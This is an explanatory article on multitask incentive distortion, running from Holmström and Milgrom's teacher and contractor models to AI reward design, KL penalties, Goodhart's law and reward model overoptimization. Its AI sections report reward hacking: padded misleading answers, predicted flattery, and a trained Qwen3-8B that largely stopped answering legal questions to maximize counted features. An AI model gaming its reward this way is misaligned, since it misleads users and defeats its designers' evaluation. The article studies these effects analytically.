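# Multitask incentive distortion in AI reward design

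## Why can it be best not to reward what can be measured?

Multitask incentive distortion is the loss that can follow when someone rewards the measurable part of a job and the person doing the job neglects the rest. The usual example is a school that bases teachers' pay on their students' test scores. The school is the *principal*, who wants something done, and the teacher is the *agent*, who does it. The school's *true objective* is everything it values in the children's education, including basic skills, curiosity, creative thinking, and the ability to write and speak well. A standardized test covers only basic skills such as arithmetic and spelling, so the score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the school rewards in place of the true objective. A teacher who wants higher pay has a reason to move hours from essays to drills, and scores can rise while the education gets worse. People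 who train AI systems face a similar choice about what to reward when they write a *reward function*, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes as a specification of the value of every combination of state and action.

Economists first studied principals and agents mostly in models with a single kind of effort. In these models, the main reason to limit performance pay is risk. The measure of output is noisy, so a large bonus makes the agent's income risky, and the principal has to pay extra for the agent to accept that risk. The best bonus is therefore between nothing and the full value of the output, as Holmström (2016) shows in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. Most employees, however, are on fixed pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why, even where good measures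 of output exist and workers respond strongly to money. Their answer starts from the fact that a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among duties.

### The model

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, t₁, t₂ and so on. These efforts cost the agent C(t), a sum of money that stands for tiredness, boredom and lost time. They bring the principal a benefit B(t), which the principal may be unable to observe. The principal does observe a set of noisy signals. In the simplest case, the signal for a task is the effort plus a random error, x = t + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ².

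The principal pays a linear wage, αx + β, where x is measured performance, β is a salary and α is the *incentive strength*, the amount the agent gains from one more unit of x. In 1987 the same two economists had proved that a linear wage is optimal when the agent works continuously and can watch the results accumulate. A salesperson with a monthly target may, after reaching it, delay further sales until the next month. A constant commission removes that reason to delay, because the next sale earns the same amount on any day.

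Neither the salary nor the noise depends on effort. The agent therefore works more on each task until the last unit of effort costs as much as it earns:

αᵢ = Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on task i. For a task without a measure, α is zero, and the agent works up to the point where more of it would start to be unpleasant. Holmström and Milgrom assume that this point lies above zero. Most teachers would teach some creative thinking for no bonus at all.

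The principal chooses α to maximize the joint surplus, which is the benefit B minus the agent's cost C and a premium of ½rα²σ² for the risk in the agent's pay, where r is the agent's aversion to risk. Both deductions count because the agent will not take the job unless the principal covers them.

The answer depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's cost of effort. They are *substitutes* if more effort on one raises the cost of additional effort on the other, as when both must fit into the same working day. They are *complements* if more effort on one lowers that cost, as when preparing a grammar lesson does half the preparation for an essay lesson. The cross-derivative of the cost function, C₁₂, is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Because these terms describe the agent's effort, two qualities can be complements in the finished product, each worth more when the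 other is present, and still be substitutes for the person who has to supply both.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Let task 1 be teaching basic skills, which the test measures, and task 2 teaching higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best incentive strength for task 1:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In the numerator, B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on basic skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of units of higher-order teaching that the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. The teacher chooses effort so that the marginal cost of the unpaid task, higher-order teaching, is zero. If more basic-skills teaching raises that marginal cost, the teacher cuts back on higher-order teaching until it returns to zero. Multiplying the ratio by B₂, the value of a unit of higher-order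 teaching, gives the value lost. The numerator subtracts this loss from B₁, which leaves the net value of an extra unit of measured effort.

The denominator accounts for risk and grows with the agent's risk aversion r and the noise σ². The bracket (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises once the agent has readjusted task 2. The faster this cost rises, the less the agent responds to money. The denominator is never below 1, so it can shrink the best reward toward zero but cannot change its sign.

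Omission and measurement error affect different parts of this fraction, though people often treat them as the same fault. *Omission*, where the proxy leaves out a valued quality, affects the numerator. *Measurement error* occurs when the proxy includes a quality but scores it wrongly, and it affects the denominator, at least when the error is random. If a school buys a more reliable arithmetic test, it lowers σ², but the proxy still omits essays.

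Suppose the agent's cost is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂), where γ sets how the tasks interact and the last term means that the agent enjoys a little of each task. Suppose also that the benefit is B = t₁ + 2t₂, so the unmeasured task is worth twice as much per unit, and that there is no noise. Then C₁₂ = γ and C₂₂ = 1, and the formula reduces to its numerator, α₁ = 1 − 2γ.

| γ | Tasks are | Best α₁ | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task |
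|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | complements | 1.5 | 2.93 | 1.73 |
| 0 | independent | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | substitutes | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | stronger substitutes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In every row, a unit of the measured task is worth 1 to the principal. When the tasks are complements, the best reward is 1.5, because each extra unit of measured effort also produces a quarter of a unit of the other task, worth another 0.5. At γ = 0.25, each extra unit instead displaces a quarter of a unit of the other task, so the best reward falls to 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the displaced work is worth as much as the work gained, so the best reward is zero.

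Suppose the principal in that last row pays the full value of 1 anyway. Measured effort triples, from 0.67 to 2, and unmeasured effort falls from 0.67 to zero. The benefit is still 2, but the agent's cost rises by 0.67. The principal has to compensate the agent for that increase, so the principal ends up 0.67 worse off. This happens even when task 1 is measured perfectly. Noise in the measure would further lower any best reward rate that is still positive. For example, with γ = 0.25 and rσ² = 1, the best reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.26.

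The formula gives a negative reward when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.6, the principal should charge the agent 0.2 for each unit of something the principal wants. Holmström and Milgrom point out that such a charge fails if the agent can easily make the measured result look worse, as a teacher surely can with test scores. The best reward is then zero across a range of cases.

Random noise is also the mildest flaw a measure can have. Holmström considers a measure equal to e₁ + e₂ when the principal values only e₁, so that e₂ is manipulation. If each kind of effort costs the agent half its square, an incentive of α leads the agent to supply α units of each, the surplus is α − α², and the best α is ½. If the measure captured e₁ alone, the best α would be 1. He gives the example of the Atlanta public schools, where an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools on the 2009 tests and found 178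 teachers and principals guilty of correcting students' answers. Their cheating made the scores an inaccurate measure of basic skills. When a teacher drops essays to drill arithmetic, the arithmetic scores remain accurate, but the students lose the work on essays.

### When any bonus is too large

The formula applies when the agent does some of both tasks. A more drastic result, Proposition 1 in Holmström and Milgrom, covers tasks that compete for the same hours, so that the agent's cost depends only on the total time worked. Their example is home remodeling, where contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though commercial construction contracts often do. Such a bonus would be easy to write, and delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner.

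The homeowner can measure some of what they want, such as timely completion, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. We can call the measurable part speed and the rest care. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus (Proposition 1).

Suppose the contractor is willing to work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and the job is worth √(t₁t₂), where t₁ is the hours spent on speed and t₂ the hours spent on care. Under a fixed wage the contractor does not mind how the hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for five and five, and the job is worth √25 = 5. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour goes to speed, because an hour on care is just as tiring and earns nothing. The contractor may even work 12 hours to earn more, but the job is then worth √(12 × 0) = 0. A penalty on speed sends all the hours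 to care, and the job is again worth zero. The contractor is willing to do both only if pay does not depend on speed at all.

Risk does not explain this result. Proposition 1 holds for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, and it would still hold if the homeowner could time the work to the second. It depends mainly on two assumptions about the contractor.

The example makes two assumptions. The first is that the contractor does some work without a bonus. If the contractor were willing to work zero hours without one, a fixed wage would also produce nothing, and there would be no unpaid care for it to protect. The second is that a contractor who doesn't mind how the hours are divided follows the homeowner's wishes. If such a contractor instead spent nine hours on speed and one on care, the fixed wage would yield √9 = 3, still better than the bonus. If the contractor liked speed and spent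 all ten hours on it, the fixed wage would yield 0 and lose its advantage.

The sudden fall from 5 to 0 happens because the hours model counts every hour the same, whatever the task. In the earlier example, where the tasks are only partial substitutes, a bonus that is slightly too large does only slight harm. Holmström and Milgrom list the hours model's assumption among their caveats because it makes all activities equal substitutes and rules out complements.

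If care can be measured, even poorly, Holmström notes that the principal can reward both tasks at equal rates, which makes the agent indifferent between them again. But noise in the care measure makes rewarding care risky, which keeps that reward low. Because the two rates have to match, the reward for speed stays low too, even if speed can be measured exactly.

### What a principal can do besides pay

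There are two ways to get an agent to do more of a task: reward that task, or make competing tasks less attractive. Lowering the bonus for a competing task is an example of the second, and Holmström and Milgrom work out several others.

The principal can divide tasks between agents according to how easy they are to measure. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of two identical agents and many small tasks, the best arrangement gives one agent the easy-to-measure tasks, with strong bonuses, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak ones. Each task goes to only one agent, because sharing it would expose both to the same noise. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking, and pay only the basic-skills teacher by results. This works only when the tasks can be separated. A machinist paid per part can always work faster by taking less care, and the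 principal can't assign speed and care on the same part to different people.

An employer can also restrict outside activities, such as a side business, that compete for an employee's working hours. A high commission already gives the employee a reason to get back to work, so the employer can be more permissive. If performance is hard to measure and the commission is therefore low, the employer should forbid more. Holmström and Milgrom interpret bureaucratic rules as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. In their model, an employer may ban the more valuable of two outside activities because it would take more time.

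Ownership matters for a similar reason. An agent who owns the equipment or client list benefits from preserving its value, so they can be paid a high commission without neglecting it. An employee who uses the firm's assets doesn't share that benefit, so a fixed wage is safer if nobody can measure the assets' loss of value.

### Evidence from workplaces

Holmström and Milgrom's discussion of ownership and outside work relies on studies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein of how electronics firms sell their components. Many of the firms used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The independents were paid only commission and could carry other manufacturers' goods, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not carry other goods. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold. In-house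 selling was also more common where non-selling work, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

Fast food offers a similar contrast. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, in effect earning a commission of at least 90 percent. The manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

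These patterns fit the theory but are weak tests of it. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper gives two explanations for the sales-force findings, one based on ownership and one on restrictions on outside work, and the data don't show which is right. For the missing completion bonuses in home remodeling, Holmström and Milgrom mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the bonus clause.

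More direct tests look at what workers do when a bonus is introduced, and the early ones gave mixed results. Most accounts of the theory open with the example of teachers, but performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved results on the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, suspected that in many such studies the workers knew someone was watching the unrewarded quality. In one experiment they cite, a journal paid referees to report on time. The referees sped up, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, got no worse, but their reports to authors, who didn't know their identities, became slightly shorter.

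So Hong and colleagues studied work whose quality was barely monitored, at five factories in Fujian, China, where 126 workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5 percent of it and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers offered a bonus for every unit above an hourly target and hired inspectors to secretly check all the output. Each worker also had a control period with an encouraging letter but no bonus.

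Output was 16.2 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The average defect rate was 0.9 percent before the experiment, 1.2 percent in the control periods and 1.6 percent under the bonus. After statistical adjustment, Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent over the control. But about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and they added a tiny constant to these zeros before taking logarithms, so the raw averages probably give a better sense of scale.

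The trade-off appeared only among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose 29 percent over the control, and their defect rate nearly doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced 3.7 percent more, with no significant change in defects. The new bonus probably had little effect on them because piece rates had already led them to favor quantity. However, the factories had chosen their own pay systems, so Hong and colleagues cannot rule out that the two groups differed in other ways.

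This is good evidence for the theory's assumption that some workers will trade quality for quantity when quantity is rewarded and quality is unobserved. It doesn't show that the bonus was a mistake, because the extra output far outweighed the extra defects and the number of sound units still rose. Hong and colleagues did not set out to test whether the scheme was profitable. A factory that can throw away a bad clock for a few cents might well keep the bonus, but a maker of burglar alarms could have reason to drop it given the same results, since a defect may surface only during a burglary.

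## Does the result carry over to an AI system's reward?

Holmström and Milgrom's theorem is about people, who get tired and expect wages. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that the designers of AI systems should learn from it anyway. They start from the claim that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers can't foresee every situation, and they may decide that covering the ones they do foresee isn't worth the engineering effort. They also value some things for which nobody yet knows how to build a reward that a system can learn from. Economists concluded long ago that complete contracts are unattainable and began looking for the best incomplete ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI researchers to do the same with rewards.

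Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then apply the multitask model to AI rewards. Getting coffee is at least two tasks for a robot, even if its designer thinks of it as one, because the robot must also avoid harming people in the break room. Similarly, a designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. Any reward for such cooperation will be unreliable. They suggest that the designer may therefore need to keep the reward for arriving quickly low so that the cooperation reward can have its full effect. They add that some easily measured outcomes should perhaps earn no reward when other important outcomes can't be rewarded.

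This short conceptual argument, which has no theorem or experiment of its own, is part of a wider paper about incomplete contracts and the laws and norms that fill their gaps. For the version published in 2019, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cut the passage to one paragraph and dropped the coffee and car examples.

### What would a weak reward be?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an employee has interests of their own, while an AI system in principle shares its designer's goal. They argue that a conflict of interest still appears as soon as the reward differs from what the designer values. But the 1991 theorem also requires an agent who weighs a wage against a private cost of effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't work out what changes when both the wage and the cost of effort are missing, so the comparison below between the 1991 model and a standard reward-maximizing agent is not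 theirs.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, expected the lack of a wage to make little difference, because an AI agent might care about some other resource, such as computing power. That may be true of an agent that gathers resources for its own purposes. But a training reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the system's behavior, not a resource the system receives and spends. Carlier and Davidson also warn that principal-agent models are brittle, since changing an assumption can change the conclusions, and this warning applies here.

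Risk aversion, one of the reasons for a low bonus, also doesn't apply to a system that maximizes its average reward. Scoring errors that average out to zero may slow training, but they don't change which behavior earns the highest average reward. But if a judge consistently overrates one kind of answer, training will favor that kind.

Another difference is that halving a worker's bonus reduces their effort, but halving every reward doesn't change what a reward maximizer does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave its consequences the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change, because it doesn't alter how *policies*, the rules by which an agent picks its actions, rank by expected reward.

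If the car's reward contains only speed, any positive weight on speed leads to the same policy, which is to drive as fast as possible. Any bonus for speed had a similar effect on the home-remodeling contractor. The homeowner could drop the bonus and still get a decent job, but a car with no reward has nothing to learn from.

A weak reward must therefore mean something else. The designer can lower the weight on speed relative to the other terms, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose, but this works only if the reward has another term, such as a rough measure of cooperation. Alternatively, the designer can keep the reward as it is and optimize it less.

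Less optimization helps only if the agent already does something worth preserving, as most teachers would teach creative thinking without a bonus. An agent trained from scratch has no such habits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns reward only for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase because they know other people would object to breaking it.

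The analogy fits a pretrained language model better than the robot with the boxes, because the model is closer to the human mover. It has learned from a large body of human writing before anyone applies a reward, and it will often be polite and coherent without being rewarded for either. The model before reward training, called the *base model*, supplies the unrewarded behavior that the theorem requires.

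### The KL penalty as incentive strength

A common way to optimize a language model's reward less is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model. The *KL divergence* measures how far it has moved. For each answer, take the logarithm of the probability under the trained model π divided by the probability under the base model π₀. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. Training maximizes

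E[proxy] − β·KL(π, π₀)

where E[proxy] is the average proxy score and β is now the weight of the penalty, not a salary. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best trained model is

π(x) = π₀(x)·exp(α·proxy(x)) / Z, with α = 1/β

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π\*. The objective can be rewritten as β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*). Only the last term depends on the trained model, and it costs nothing exactly when π equals π\*.

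Dividing the objective by β gives α·E[proxy] − KL(π, π₀). This has the same form as the worker's problem, a bonus rate times measured performance minus a cost. The KL term is zero for the base model, whose behavior corresponds to the work the teacher would do unpaid. The size of the reward matters again, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling α. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^α. So α measures incentive strength, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity "reward strength". Unlike an employer, who must compensate a worker for effort, the designer doesn't have to compensate a model for moving away from its base, and so can choose the α that gives the highest true value.

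Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. A careful answer has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. An ordinary answer has 0 for both. A padded answer looks thorough but misleads the reader, so its proxy score is 2 but its true value is −5. The base model gives these answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.799 and 0.001.

| α | Careful | Ordinary | Padded | Average proxy score | Average true value |
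|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.403 | 0.592 | 0.005 | 0.414 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.343 | 0.023 | 0.681 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.153 | 0.077 | 0.924 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 0.743 | 0.054 | 0.203 | 1.148 | −0.271 |

At first the true value rises, because the reward mostly replaces ordinary answers with careful ones. It peaks at about 0.52, when α is a little above 2. After that, the growing share of padded answers lowers the true value more than the extra careful answers raise it, though the proxy score keeps rising. Korbak and colleagues show that, in general, the best model without any penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, which here is the padded one, worth −5.

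True value rises and then falls because of how the formula responds to α. As α rises, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value among the model's current answers. The average proxy score rises at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative. The ratio of these rates is the true value gained for each extra point of proxy. It corresponds to the numerator in Holmström and Milgrom's formula, which gave the net value of an extra unit of measured effort. Whether the reward helps or harms thus depends on how far the model has already moved. An extra point of proxy raises true value by about 0.92 at α = 0 but lowers it by about 1.6 at α = 3.

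The table doesn't show whether the fault is omission or measurement error. If the proxy is supposed to score overall quality, it scores the padded answer wrongly, and a better judge would fix that. If the proxy counts only supporting detail, and the padded answer really contains twice as much, then the score is correct but the proxy omits accuracy, so the designer needs to add a criterion. The KL penalty acts the same way in both cases.

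Rare errors like this are easy to miss. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that usually gives good answers but, with a small probability, gives bad ones that the judge overrates. If the judge is wrong by 2 points on one answer in a thousand, its mean squared error on the base model's answers is only 0.004, so it looks accurate. Yet with enough optimization, the model gives almost only bad answers.

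A reward can also be too weak. Wang and colleagues consider a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time, where the user values the responses at 1 and 2 respectively. With α = 1 and the user's own values as the reward, the trained model is neutral only 23 percent of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the designer exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral share rises to 69 percent and the average value to 1.69. Tripling the gap between the rewards has the same effect as raising α from 1 to 3. The stronger reward helps here because it ranks the responses correctly and the user prefers the response that the base model rarely gives.

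Developers don't always choose α with this trade-off in mind. According to *EXPO* (2026), methods for training models to reason usually give the KL penalty a fixed weight or switch it off. The paper proposes loosening the penalty when the model gets most of a batch of questions wrong and tightening it when the model gets most of them right. Without a penalty, developers can still stop training at a chosen KL divergence, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes as an implicit form of the same restraint.

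### Is distortion inevitable?

The three-answer example shows that a strong reward can do harm. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes the broader claim that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation leaves out, whatever the training method.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Effort on a quality improves that quality alone, with diminishing returns. Each quality has a weight w in the true objective, and each evaluated quality also has a weight r in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

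- λr + (1 − λ)w for an evaluated quality
- (1 − λ)w for an omitted quality

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, with the true objective driving the rest. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

Their *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's. It equals 1 − λ for every omitted quality and is higher for every evaluated one. They prove that omitted qualities never get more effort than under the ideal division, and that the total true value falls short of the ideal. They also argue that designers can calculate the index before deployment by inspecting the reward model directly and asking experts what the true weights should be. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome correct one, the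 reward model will put too much weight on pleasing the user, and designers could use the index to predict flattery.

Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation covers only accuracy, also with a weight of 1. Let λ be 0.5 and the budget be 10 units of effort, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal division is 5 units on each. The agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it spends 8 units on accuracy and 2 on brevity. The true value is √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24 instead of 4.47, a loss of about 5 percent.

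With a fixed budget, whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang state that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but if the evaluation's weight on accuracy falls to 0.8, accuracy has an index of 0.9 and still gets 7.6 units, well above the ideal 5.

The word "inevitable" also overstates what the proof shows. At λ = 0, the agent in this model already pursues the true objective perfectly, so no reward could improve its behavior. The proof therefore shows that a partly evaluated agent falls short of an ideal agent, not that the reward made it worse than the base model it started from. In the three-answer example, training at α = 2 more than doubles the true value, though it still falls short of the ideal of a careful answer every time.

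A more serious limit is the assumption that each unit of effort improves only one quality. Together with the fixed budget, this makes all qualities substitutes, as in Holmström and Milgrom's hours model. Wang and Huang concede that a model's reasoning may improve accuracy and coherence together, but say this weakens the distortion without removing it.

Suppose the example includes coherence as a third quality with a true weight of 1, the evaluation omits it, and each unit of reasoning improves accuracy and coherence equally. The ideal is now 8 units of reasoning and 2 of editing for brevity, but the agent chooses 9 and 1. Coherence ends up above its ideal level, at 3 instead of 2.83. Brevity still falls below its ideal level, but the total loss is only 1 percent. So the result that no omitted quality gets more than its ideal share fails once qualities can improve together.

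Other models allow for such links. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, also give a language model a budget, representing the computing power it may use on an answer. But they add constraints that link the features of an answer, so that a model may, for instance, be unable to avoid making things up without getting worse in other ways. They compare these links to substitutes and complements among a worker's tasks. Which features help or hinder one another then depends on the particular language model and has to be measured.

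Wang and Huang's other main claim is that distortion grows without limit as agents get more tools, such as web search or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, so the number of qualities grows roughly as the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero.

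Their assumptions imply the shrinking share but not the growing distortion. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the evaluation covers five qualities per tool, with all weights still at 1 and the same square-root returns as in the earlier example.

| Tools | Qualities | Evaluated | Loss of true value, λ = 0.5 | Loss of true value, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
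| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 23% |

The loss can be severe when the evaluation dominates the agent's behavior, as it does at λ = 0.9. In both columns, the loss rises and then falls. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it draws little effort away from everything else, and the agent's remaining concern for the true objective guides most of its work. The model assumes this concern, and a real agent may have less of it.

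Counting qualities also understates what one good test can do. Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single overall score could cover all the interactions between tools, and reply that such a score has only one dimension. But the true objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score that matched it would cause no distortion. Real scores won't match it exactly, but a test that runs a finished program and checks the output can catch mistakes in many combinations of tools at once, though it wouldn't show whether another programmer could read the code.

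## Does optimizing the measured qualities damage the others?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen, following an earlier classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is noisy, so the top scorers are partly lucky. A coach who chooses basketball players only by height will find that they play less well than their height suggests. In the *extremal* variant, strong optimization reaches unusual cases where the normal link between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent manipulates the proxy.

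In all four variants, the proxy becomes a less accurate measure of what it should track. Multitask distortion can happen even if the proxy stays accurate, as when arithmetic drills crowd out essays. Writers on AI often treat the two problems as one. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, puts both under "objective compression", the reduction of many human values to a simple score. That is a fair description of both, but a better judge can correct only the first problem, because it still doesn't score the qualities that were left out.

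### A model in which every measure is accurate

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a proxy omits some of what a person values. In their model, the person values L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes (J < L). The robot measures those J attributes perfectly, so omission is the proxy's only flaw. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

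Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, which is their sum. Suppose that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

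| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the best point, the harm to diversity and well-being from each further gain in the proxy outweighs the benefit.

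Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state (Theorem 1). If diversity were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and get a higher proxy score. They point out that whether this outcome is bad depends on how low the floor is and how much the person minds.

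Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited loss, where the robot eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens if, for every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue and diversity, and each extra unit of revenue reduces diversity by exactly one unit. If the true value is their sum, the robot can trade one for the other forever without doing any harm, so the condition fails. Suppose instead that an attribute at level s adds −e^(−s) to the true value, so that more of it is always better but each extra unit adds less. With both attributes at 0, the true value is −2. It falls to about −3.1 with revenue at 1 and diversity at −1, and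 to about −148 at 5 and −5, and it keeps falling without limit as the robot trades away more diversity.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommendation system as a case of Theorem 2, but the losses in that example are limited. Attention use depends on the square of diversity, so lowering diversity from 0 to −1 uses up attention instead of freeing it, and the robot gains nothing by going below 0. The theorem's most alarming conclusion therefore requires an omitted quality that can keep getting worse while still freeing resources. The robot also optimizes its proxy as far as possible, whereas a KL penalty or early stopping would halt a language model's optimization sooner.

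They also describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to require the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room for the other two to grow, so the robot avoids harm but improves nothing. Telling a robot to preserve many attributes that nobody has written down is also hard.

The other is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This fails if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. The person should then choose for the proxy the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the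 example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person must stop the robot. The robot has to work slowly enough for the person to notice, and the person has to know how much every attribute matters, including the omitted ones.

Sahoo and Shenk (*Better Call Reward*, 2026) produced a similar conflict in a real language model, where the shared resource was the limited length of the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded citations, legal jargon and word count, but not answering the question. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was instructed to put its answer last. After training, the average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and the share with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent,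 because a missing answer counted as wrong.

Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room to answer. In either case, the reward's counts were accurate, and the damage was to something the reward didn't count. The reward was deliberately crude, so the experiment shows that leaving something out of a reward can ruin a model's answers, but not how often this happens in practice.

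### Overoptimization of learned reward models

Better-known experiments concern measurement error. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its score as the reward. *Overoptimization* is the range in which the true outcome worsens as the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. They then optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

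The true score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

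Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the true score and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of true score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the trained model produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that further optimization can be useless or even harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are.

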